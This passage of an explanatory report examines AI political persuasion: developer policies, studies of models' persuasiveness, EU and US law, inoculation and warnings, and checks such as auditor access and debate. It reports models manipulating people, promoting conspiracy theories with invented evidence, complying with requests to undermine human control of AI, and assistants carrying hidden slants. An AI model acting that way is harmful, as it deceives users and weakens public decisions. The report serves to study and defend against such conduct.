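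A rough calculation supports them. Only people who start out disagreeing can change sides. If about 200 of them talked with each model and about half changed sides, then

smallest difference the test would reliably detect ≈ √(16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 14 percentage points

A new model could be 10 points more effective than the old one and still be judged no more dangerous. The later study, with 10,101 people, was large enough to detect a smaller difference, but it tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so it doesn't show whether the newer model is more persuasive than the older one.

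OpenAI went in the opposite direction. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for severe risks, used to score each model for persuasion, and OpenAI could not release one that still scored "high" after safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* notes that the company dropped this category in 2025. In the new version, published that April, OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for a severe risk. OpenAI said it would rely instead on rules against using its products to manipulate political views, and on investigations of influence operations. It also argued that much of the problem needs society-wide solutions.

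Those criteria require harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and the harm must be immediate or irreparable. They fit a bioweapon better than a propaganda campaign. If a faction won an election with AI propaganda and then took over the courts, the harm might not meet the criteria until it was too late to act. OpenAI therefore no longer blocks the release of a model it finds extremely persuasive, but it can still ban users if there is evidence that they ran a covert campaign.

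Anthropic has also relied mainly on usage rules. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said it didn't understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Its September 2025 usage rules replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying material with narrower bans on deceiving voters, disrupting democratic processes and targeting voters for a campaign. The system cards, or safety reports, that accompany its models have covered political even-handedness, which is different from persuasiveness. xAI's approach to manipulation is closer to Google DeepMind's. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists manipulation with weapons and cyberattacks among the capabilities the company assesses.

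None of these tests measures how much a model increases a particular user's power. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that evaluators should assess this. A model might add little to the power of a lone propagandist but a great deal to that of a broadcaster, which already has an audience, or of the company that runs the assistant.

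### Refusals, monitoring and audits

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) found that many models would try to persuade a simulated listener to support something harmful, such as an extremist cause, even though they always refused to help with it directly. In a February 2026 update, Kowal and colleagues tested newer models on the same kinds of extreme topic. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion in fewer than 10% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro did so in almost all cases, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its rate fell to about 25% when it reasoned for longer before answering.

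The results for GPT and Claude show that developers can train models to refuse such requests. But these refusals offer little protection against mass persuasion, because a persuader rarely needs an extreme topic. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still complied with at least 80% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control of AI, and commercial models readily produced arguments about housing and tuition fees in the experiments on ordinary politics. A developer could make its models refuse those requests too, but they would then also refuse students preparing for a debate and charities that want a leaflet.

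Developers monitor what a customer does over weeks. One request for a comment in the voice of a worried father is harmless, but four hundred from one account suggest a campaign. OpenAI found the "false front" operations among its own users, but banned operators can move to another company's model.

Training a model to be accurate would make its persuasion more honest but not necessarily weaker, since false claims seemed to work no better than true ones in the British experiments. Training for political balance has a different limit. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and checked whether the answers were equally helpful. A model can pass this test by arguing equally well for whichever side is asking, which is fair to its users but doesn't protect the people those users want to persuade.

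By comparing an assistant's answers with those of a neutral one, outside auditors could cheaply detect a slant that applies to everybody. A slant aimed at a few people is much harder to find. Suppose that the assistant favours one side in 55% of its answers rather than 50%, but only for 1% of its users. Among all answers, the difference shrinks to 0.05 percentage points, and an auditor who samples at random needs

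answers from each assistant ≈ 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0005² = 16 million

The audit would work much better if auditors could read the assistant's hidden instructions and training records, or real conversations with the names removed. Companies would have to agree to this, or a law would have to require it.

All of these safeguards depend on a company controlling the model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may let people remove its safeguards. The operator of the small Llama model that matched GPT-4o after tuning would need no permission to make it argue for a given position, and nobody else would see its conversations. They would still have to find listeners, so defences that limit reach matter more against small open models than anything a developer does.

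### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

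A chatbot that frightened a pensioner into handing over her savings would probably meet these conditions. An assistant that moved ten million voters by two points each on a bill about its own maker probably wouldn't, because it would be hard to name anyone it had significantly harmed. The article does cover harm to groups, so a court could take a broader view. Akbulut and colleagues used a lower threshold for harm in their own experiments, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

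Regulators would also struggle to prove that the technique changed the decision. They would need an experiment, but the company has the users and data to run one. Gemini's results make the proof harder. If a model uses many manipulative tactics but they barely make it more effective, evidence that it used them doesn't show that they caused the harm.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Companies that sign the code must assess this risk, decide in advance how much they will accept, and report to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

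These duties concern only the most powerful models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion fragments of text as Meta's small Llama was,

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of text = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³

That is about a fourteenth of the limit, and tuning the model to persuade would add very little to the total. The EU can designate smaller models individually, but it would first have to know about them. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it may not apply to some of the states best able to run a large operation.

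### Election deepfakes in American courts

The United States has no comparable federal ban, but more than two dozen states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Texas passed the first in 2019, making it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. Other states require a label instead. The Texas law would not cover a deepfake advertisement released in March before a November election. It would cover a video like those from Storm-1516 if it were published within the 30 days, but Texas can't arrest the people in Russia who make them.

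California passed two much broader laws in 2024. One banned the distribution of materially deceptive election content for 120 days before a vote, and in some cases for 60 days after it. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with a synthetic version of her voice, challenged both laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee also sued separately.

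In October 2024, Judge John Mendez suspended most of the first law, which he called "a hammer instead of a scalpel". Satirists could avoid the ban only by adding a label in text so large that it would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. In August 2025, the judge struck down both laws, ruling that the ban on distribution violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

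Kohls also challenged Minnesota's criminal law. In January 2025, a federal judge declined to suspend it because Kohls labelled his videos as parody and so wasn't at risk of prosecution, and because the other plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

### Free speech in a private conversation

The objection to all such laws is that governments shouldn't decide which political statements are too deceptive to publish. The officials who enforce the law may owe their jobs to the party that a video mocks. People who fear prosecution will delete lawful satire along with the fakes. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false, and several justices wrote that the usual remedy for a lie is a true reply. The evidence gives the objection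 some support, since nobody proposes to ban fake scandals in writing, and deepfakes of the same stories have so far deceived people about as often.

But people can only answer a false claim with the truth if they know someone made it. Rivals can respond to a deepfake on television within hours, but they can't see what an assistant told ten million people in private, with a different argument for each of them. This doesn't justify letting officials judge those arguments, but it does support rules that make the persuasion visible. Without punishing anyone for an opinion, a law could require companies to publish their assistants' standing instructions on political subjects and give auditors a sample of conversations.

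A disclosure requirement could still fail in court, because American judges also limit what the state can force companies to disclose. In September 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A requirement to hand over data without describing or defending any policy might have a better chance. Lawmakers could also keep narrow bans on the clearest frauds, such as using a cloned voice to give voters the wrong polling date, since a lie about when to vote adds nothing to a debate.

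## Helping people resist and check persuasion

Outsiders can hardly inspect private conversations with an assistant, so some of the protection has to come from the user. Short lessons in manipulation techniques help people recognise them, but the benefit is small and may disappear in a realistic social media feed. Warning people about a chatbot's purpose has worked better, reducing its persuasive effect by up to about half. A personal AI assistant that checks claims made by other AI systems might do more, since conversations with AI models can correct false beliefs as well as create them. But being right won't necessarily make the assistant more persuasive, because in experiments AI models were about as persuasive when arguing for false claims as when arguing against them.

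### A weakened dose

Prebunking prepares people for misleading material before they see it. The usual method is psychological inoculation, which William McGuire developed in 1961 by analogy with vaccination, according to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026). Some inoculations deal with one false claim, as APA's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* explains, and others with a technique that many false claims share. Inoculations against techniques seem better suited to countering AI persuaders, because nobody can list in advance the claims a model will generate.

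Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five videos of about a minute and a half. Each has the same parts:

1. Warn viewers that somebody may try to manipulate them.
2. Explain the technique. A false dichotomy, for example, offers two choices as if there were no others, such as better schools or safer streets.
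3. Show a harmless example. The examples are fictional and funny, and one comes from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

Viewers then practised on ten invented social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral. They recognised the technique better than people who had watched an unrelated video, by an average of 0.50 standard deviations across the five videos. The gains were smaller for telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (0.21) and for deciding what to share (0.17).

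The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked some viewers one question within a day. Viewers did better than people who hadn't seen a video, but the improvement was just below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. If half the people who hadn't seen a video answered correctly, 54 or 55 of every hundred viewers would.

Newer videos have had similarly modest effects. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, 2026) tested three videos that had reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. Among 19,735 people aged 45 and over, the effects ranged from about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations.

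The effects also fade. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed three formats for about a month. Their results, again in standard deviations, were:

| Format | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one claim (that scientists disagree on climate change) | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
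| Game in which players spread fake news | 0.78 | 0.24, within the range of chance | Not detectable |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not tested in the main experiment | 0.23 |

The best predictor of how long the lesson worked was how much of it people remembered. A second video that repeated how to spot the technique raised the effect at 29 days to 0.44, while one that only repeated the threat barely helped. The evidence on videos is inconsistent, though. Maertens and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the effect can last a month, but write in their discussion that it lost significance within two weeks.

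### More discerning or only more suspicious?

A lesson that made people distrust everything would also protect them from lies, but they would reject accurate news too. Researchers separate the two results with a measure from signal detection theory:

discrimination = z(share of false items called false) − z(share of true items called false)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a reader labels 60% of false headlines false, but also 30% of true ones. That gives a score of 0.78. If a lesson raises these figures to 75% and 45%, the reader catches more falsehoods, but the score rises only to 0.80 because the lesson has made the reader more suspicious but hardly better at telling true headlines from false ones. If the figures instead become 70% and 20%, the score rises to 1.37.

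Earlier work on two prebunking games suggested that players mostly became more suspicious. A larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues), combined 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants. It found that games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information without making them more sceptical overall.

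However, people who can recognise a manipulation technique may still fail to recognise a falsehood. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies in which lessons about emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but helped them tell true from false only if they also received a reminder to think about accuracy. Emotional content isn't necessarily false, since an accurate report of a massacre is emotional too.

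In most of these experiments, researchers asked participants directly whether a post was manipulative. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) instead let people scroll, like and share as usual, and interrupted them with the video about emotional language. The video reduced the sharing of manipulative posts when the feed consisted entirely of posts invented to test that one technique, but the effect disappeared when the feed contained real posts or invented posts that used other techniques.

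*Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* reports a British simulation experiment with 2,430 people in which inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation posts, though inoculation has failed in some other simulations.

Evidence from a real platform is harder to get. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, aimed video advertisements at 967,640 Twitter users and found no meaningful change in what they posted. But only about 7.5% of those users could have seen a video. If the videos had cut sharing of misinformation by 10% among them, average sharing across the whole group would have fallen by less than 1%, which the study could easily have missed.

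### Warnings before a conversation

A chatbot can mix helpful and manipulative replies and adjust to objections, so lessons designed for social media posts may not work for chatbots. Two recent experiments tested simpler warnings, given just before people talked with an AI persuader.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5. They first warned some participants that language models can have motives of their own, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in participants' opinions by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Also telling them which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference. Participants' general trust in AI hardly fell.

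The 48% figure is the average of the percentage reductions for each topic. The average reduction in points was 2.06, about a quarter of the typical 8.42-point change without a warning. The two averages weight topics differently, so a warning could prevent well under half of the change. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a clearer effect. Their 1,500 British participants talked with the same chatbot about one of 60 policies, after seeing different notices:

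| Notice | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no difference because nearly everyone knew they were talking with an AI model even without it. The full notice told them something new by quoting the instructions, including the one to conceal the chatbot's goal. Because it revealed both, the experiment can't show whether the goal or the concealment put people off.

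A notice like this depends on the persuader being honest about its instructions. A propagandist won't disclose them, and a company might publish a harmless version instead of the real one. General warnings don't need the persuader's cooperation, since a school or a newspaper can give them. But people may stop noticing a warning they see every day, and neither experiment tested that.

Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about bias, for instance, made a chatbot less effective at correcting misconceptions. A government could likewise make its citizens distrust honest foreign reporting by warning them that foreign journalists manipulate their readers.

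### Removing a false belief and planting one

Conversations with AI have been unusually good at weakening beliefs that people tend to defend. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,190 believers described a conspiracy theory and the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

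A fall of a fifth in belief would take someone from 80 to 64 on a scale of 0 to 100. The psychologist Robbie Sutton points out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory. He thinks the needs that attracted them to it remain.

The method works in the other direction too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

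| Version | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model planted beliefs about as effectively as it removed them, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference. Someone who wonders whether aircraft trails contain chemicals gets a patient, well-organised answer to that worry, full of details that sound factual. The answer can feel the same whether the details are real or invented, and people rarely notice inaccurate claims during a conversation.

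The truth had an advantage on some measures. In the first experiment, belief moved by 40 points or more for 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory, but for only 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In a fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post. The share who would publicly support their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard arguments against it, but rose by less than nine points after arguments for it, whichever model was used. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than what they privately believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation.

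### Rules about accuracy

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to plant conspiracy beliefs by roughly two-thirds and left its ability to remove them almost intact. The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't try to promote the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. Where it did argue for the theory, it kept only 64% of its former effect, or about 7.6 points. Together these give

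0.85 × 7.6 + 0.15 × (−14.4) ≈ 4.3 points

which is close to the measured 4.6. Costello and colleagues emphasise the conversations in which the model changed sides, but on this arithmetic about half of the drop came from weaker arguments.

The rule can't stop a model from misleading people by choosing which true statements to make. In the quarter of conversations where the claims were most accurate, arguments for a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

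A propagandist also has no reason to write such a rule into a model's instructions, so it protects the public only if the developer builds it in. The fourth experiment, which allowed models to invent evidence, showed how much developers differ. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. This is good evidence that a capable model can have such a safeguard, but the safeguard doesn't help if the model's owner can remove it.

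### An assistant that checks the persuader

Each person could have an AI assistant that reads along with them, checks claims, gives opposing arguments and points out attempts to pressure them. *AI Watchdog* presents an early version, an agent that looks for manipulation in conversations with other AI systems. When the assistant should interrupt is an open question, because people may forget an early warning by the time it matters but may have already made up their minds if it comes late.

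Suppose a chatbot tells a retired teacher that a new pension law will cut her payments by a third and urges her to vote against it. Her own AI assistant finds that the cut applies only to people who retire after 2040. The assistant should tell her this, give the best arguments on each side, and point out that the chatbot has said three times that she must decide tonight. A tool that only marked sentences as true or false would help her less, because the chatbot could still sway her with true statements about pension cuts in other countries.

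The experiments with conspiracy theories are somewhat encouraging. In the first one, the researchers told participants after the misleading conversation that the AI had deceived them, and an AI then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversation. But this is close to a best case. The deception had already been identified, the correcting AI had the whole first conversation to work from, and the correction came immediately afterwards, to people who had no choice about listening.

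Outside an experiment, the assistant would first have to serve its user's interests. The company behind it might earn money from the chatbot's sponsor, or want the same law to fail. Users can hardly check this themselves, but outside auditors could test the assistant for bias, and a company whose users pay it directly at least has a reason to keep their trust.

The assistant also has to be independent of the persuader, though it can be the same model. In the second experiment, one copy of GPT-4o corrected falsehoods that another copy had told, because the two had different instructions. But if one company wrote both sets of instructions, the user couldn't rely on the second opinion. Two models trained on similar data may also share a mistake, and the user would take their agreement as confirmation.

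The assistant must also be about as capable as the persuader. It has to notice what the persuader left out, though it doesn't have to out-argue the persuader on every point. A superintelligence could make a case in which a weaker assistant would find nothing wrong, and the user would then trust that case more than if nobody had checked it.

Even a good checker misleads people when it makes a mistake. Imagine a reader who judges 60 of 100 claims correctly alone, and a checker that gets 85 right. If the reader always follows it and the two make unrelated mistakes, then

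claims it corrects = 85 × 0.4 = 34

claims it spoils = 15 × 0.6 = 9

The reader gains overall but now gets nine claims wrong that they would otherwise have judged correctly. Those nine may matter more than the others, for instance if they concern yesterday's events, which reliable sources don't yet cover. Real correctors make such mistakes too. When GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, 4.0% of its relevant claims were false, even though it had been told to be accurate. It made about 12 relevant claims per conversation, which works out to about one false claim every two conversations.

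Finally, an assistant can help only if the user is willing to listen to it. Participants in these experiments had to read the warning or the correction, but the retired teacher can switch her assistant off. She probably will if it interrupts whenever an advertisement or a friend tries to persuade her. People may also choose an assistant that shares their politics and never challenges them. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so the people most willing to follow a good assistant may also be the most vulnerable to one that manipulates them.

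### If both sides have superhuman help

AI safety researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to judge answers they couldn't work out themselves. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. The researchers hope that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one.

Suppose a long argument has 20 steps, one of them false, and a listener has time to check five. If the listener recognises a false step 70% of the time on looking at it closely,

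chance of catching the mistake alone = (5 ÷ 20) × 0.7 = 17.5%

An honest opponent who points to the false step raises the chance to 70%. But the dishonest side can attack sound steps just as confidently, and the listener then has to decide which objection is right. If the question requires a doctorate in economics, the listener may do little better than guess. When an argument misleads using only true statements, there is no false step to point to, so the honest side has to explain why the omitted facts matter. That explanation is harder to verify than a quotation or a sum.

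Costello and colleagues' results suggest that truth has no large built-in advantage when only one side speaks. They are weaker evidence about what happens when both sides compete, because no participant heard both argue at once. The correction did beat the conspiracy theory, but it always came last and carried the researchers' authority. A better test would vary which side spoke last, tell participants nothing about who was lying, and give the two sides models of different strength.

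If both sides had equally capable superintelligences, people would probably be best able to find the truth on questions that events soon settle. For example, a listener can wait to see whether a bank opens on Monday. But if the question is what effect a tax will have over twenty years, both systems could produce more evidence than anyone could read in a lifetime, and people might go back to trusting the side they already trusted.

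### Deciding more slowly

Some defences make persuasion matter less without making anyone harder to persuade, and the simplest is delay. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect of a conversation with an AI model fell by about 60% in a month and 85% within ten months. If a country voted twice on an important change, some months apart, much of the effect of a single burst of persuasion would fade before the second vote. Similarly, Sweden's parliament can normally change the constitution only by voting for the same text twice, with a general election in between.

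Delaying a decision does little against persuasion that never stops, such as an assistant's constant slant. In an epidemic or a war, waiting ten months can also do more harm than a bad decision. Delay makes most sense for changes that are hard to reverse, such as new powers for a leader or permanent authority for an AI system.

Meeting in person lets people find out what an assistant has told others in private. A hundred citizens who spend several weekends studying a pension law can compare what they have heard, question experts from both sides and notice if their assistants all left out the same fact. If the citizens are chosen at random, an AI trying to persuade them can't prepare for them individually until it knows who they are.

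Random selection doesn't remove the beliefs people already hold. If a campaign has already convinced 40% of the country, about 40 of the hundred people selected will arrive convinced. Those selected may also ask their AI assistants about the day's discussion each evening, and once their names are public, a campaign can target just them instead of the whole electorate.

Courts, election officials and statistical agencies can also make decisions that don't depend on what is spreading online. A judge has to hear the other side before ruling, and officials can count paper ballots in front of observers from every party. But only a few people make these decisions, and a persuader could study them one at a time. Slow procedures also protect whoever is already in power. If a faction won by manipulation before the safeguards were in place, the same procedures would delay voters who discovered the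 deception and wanted to undo what the faction had done.
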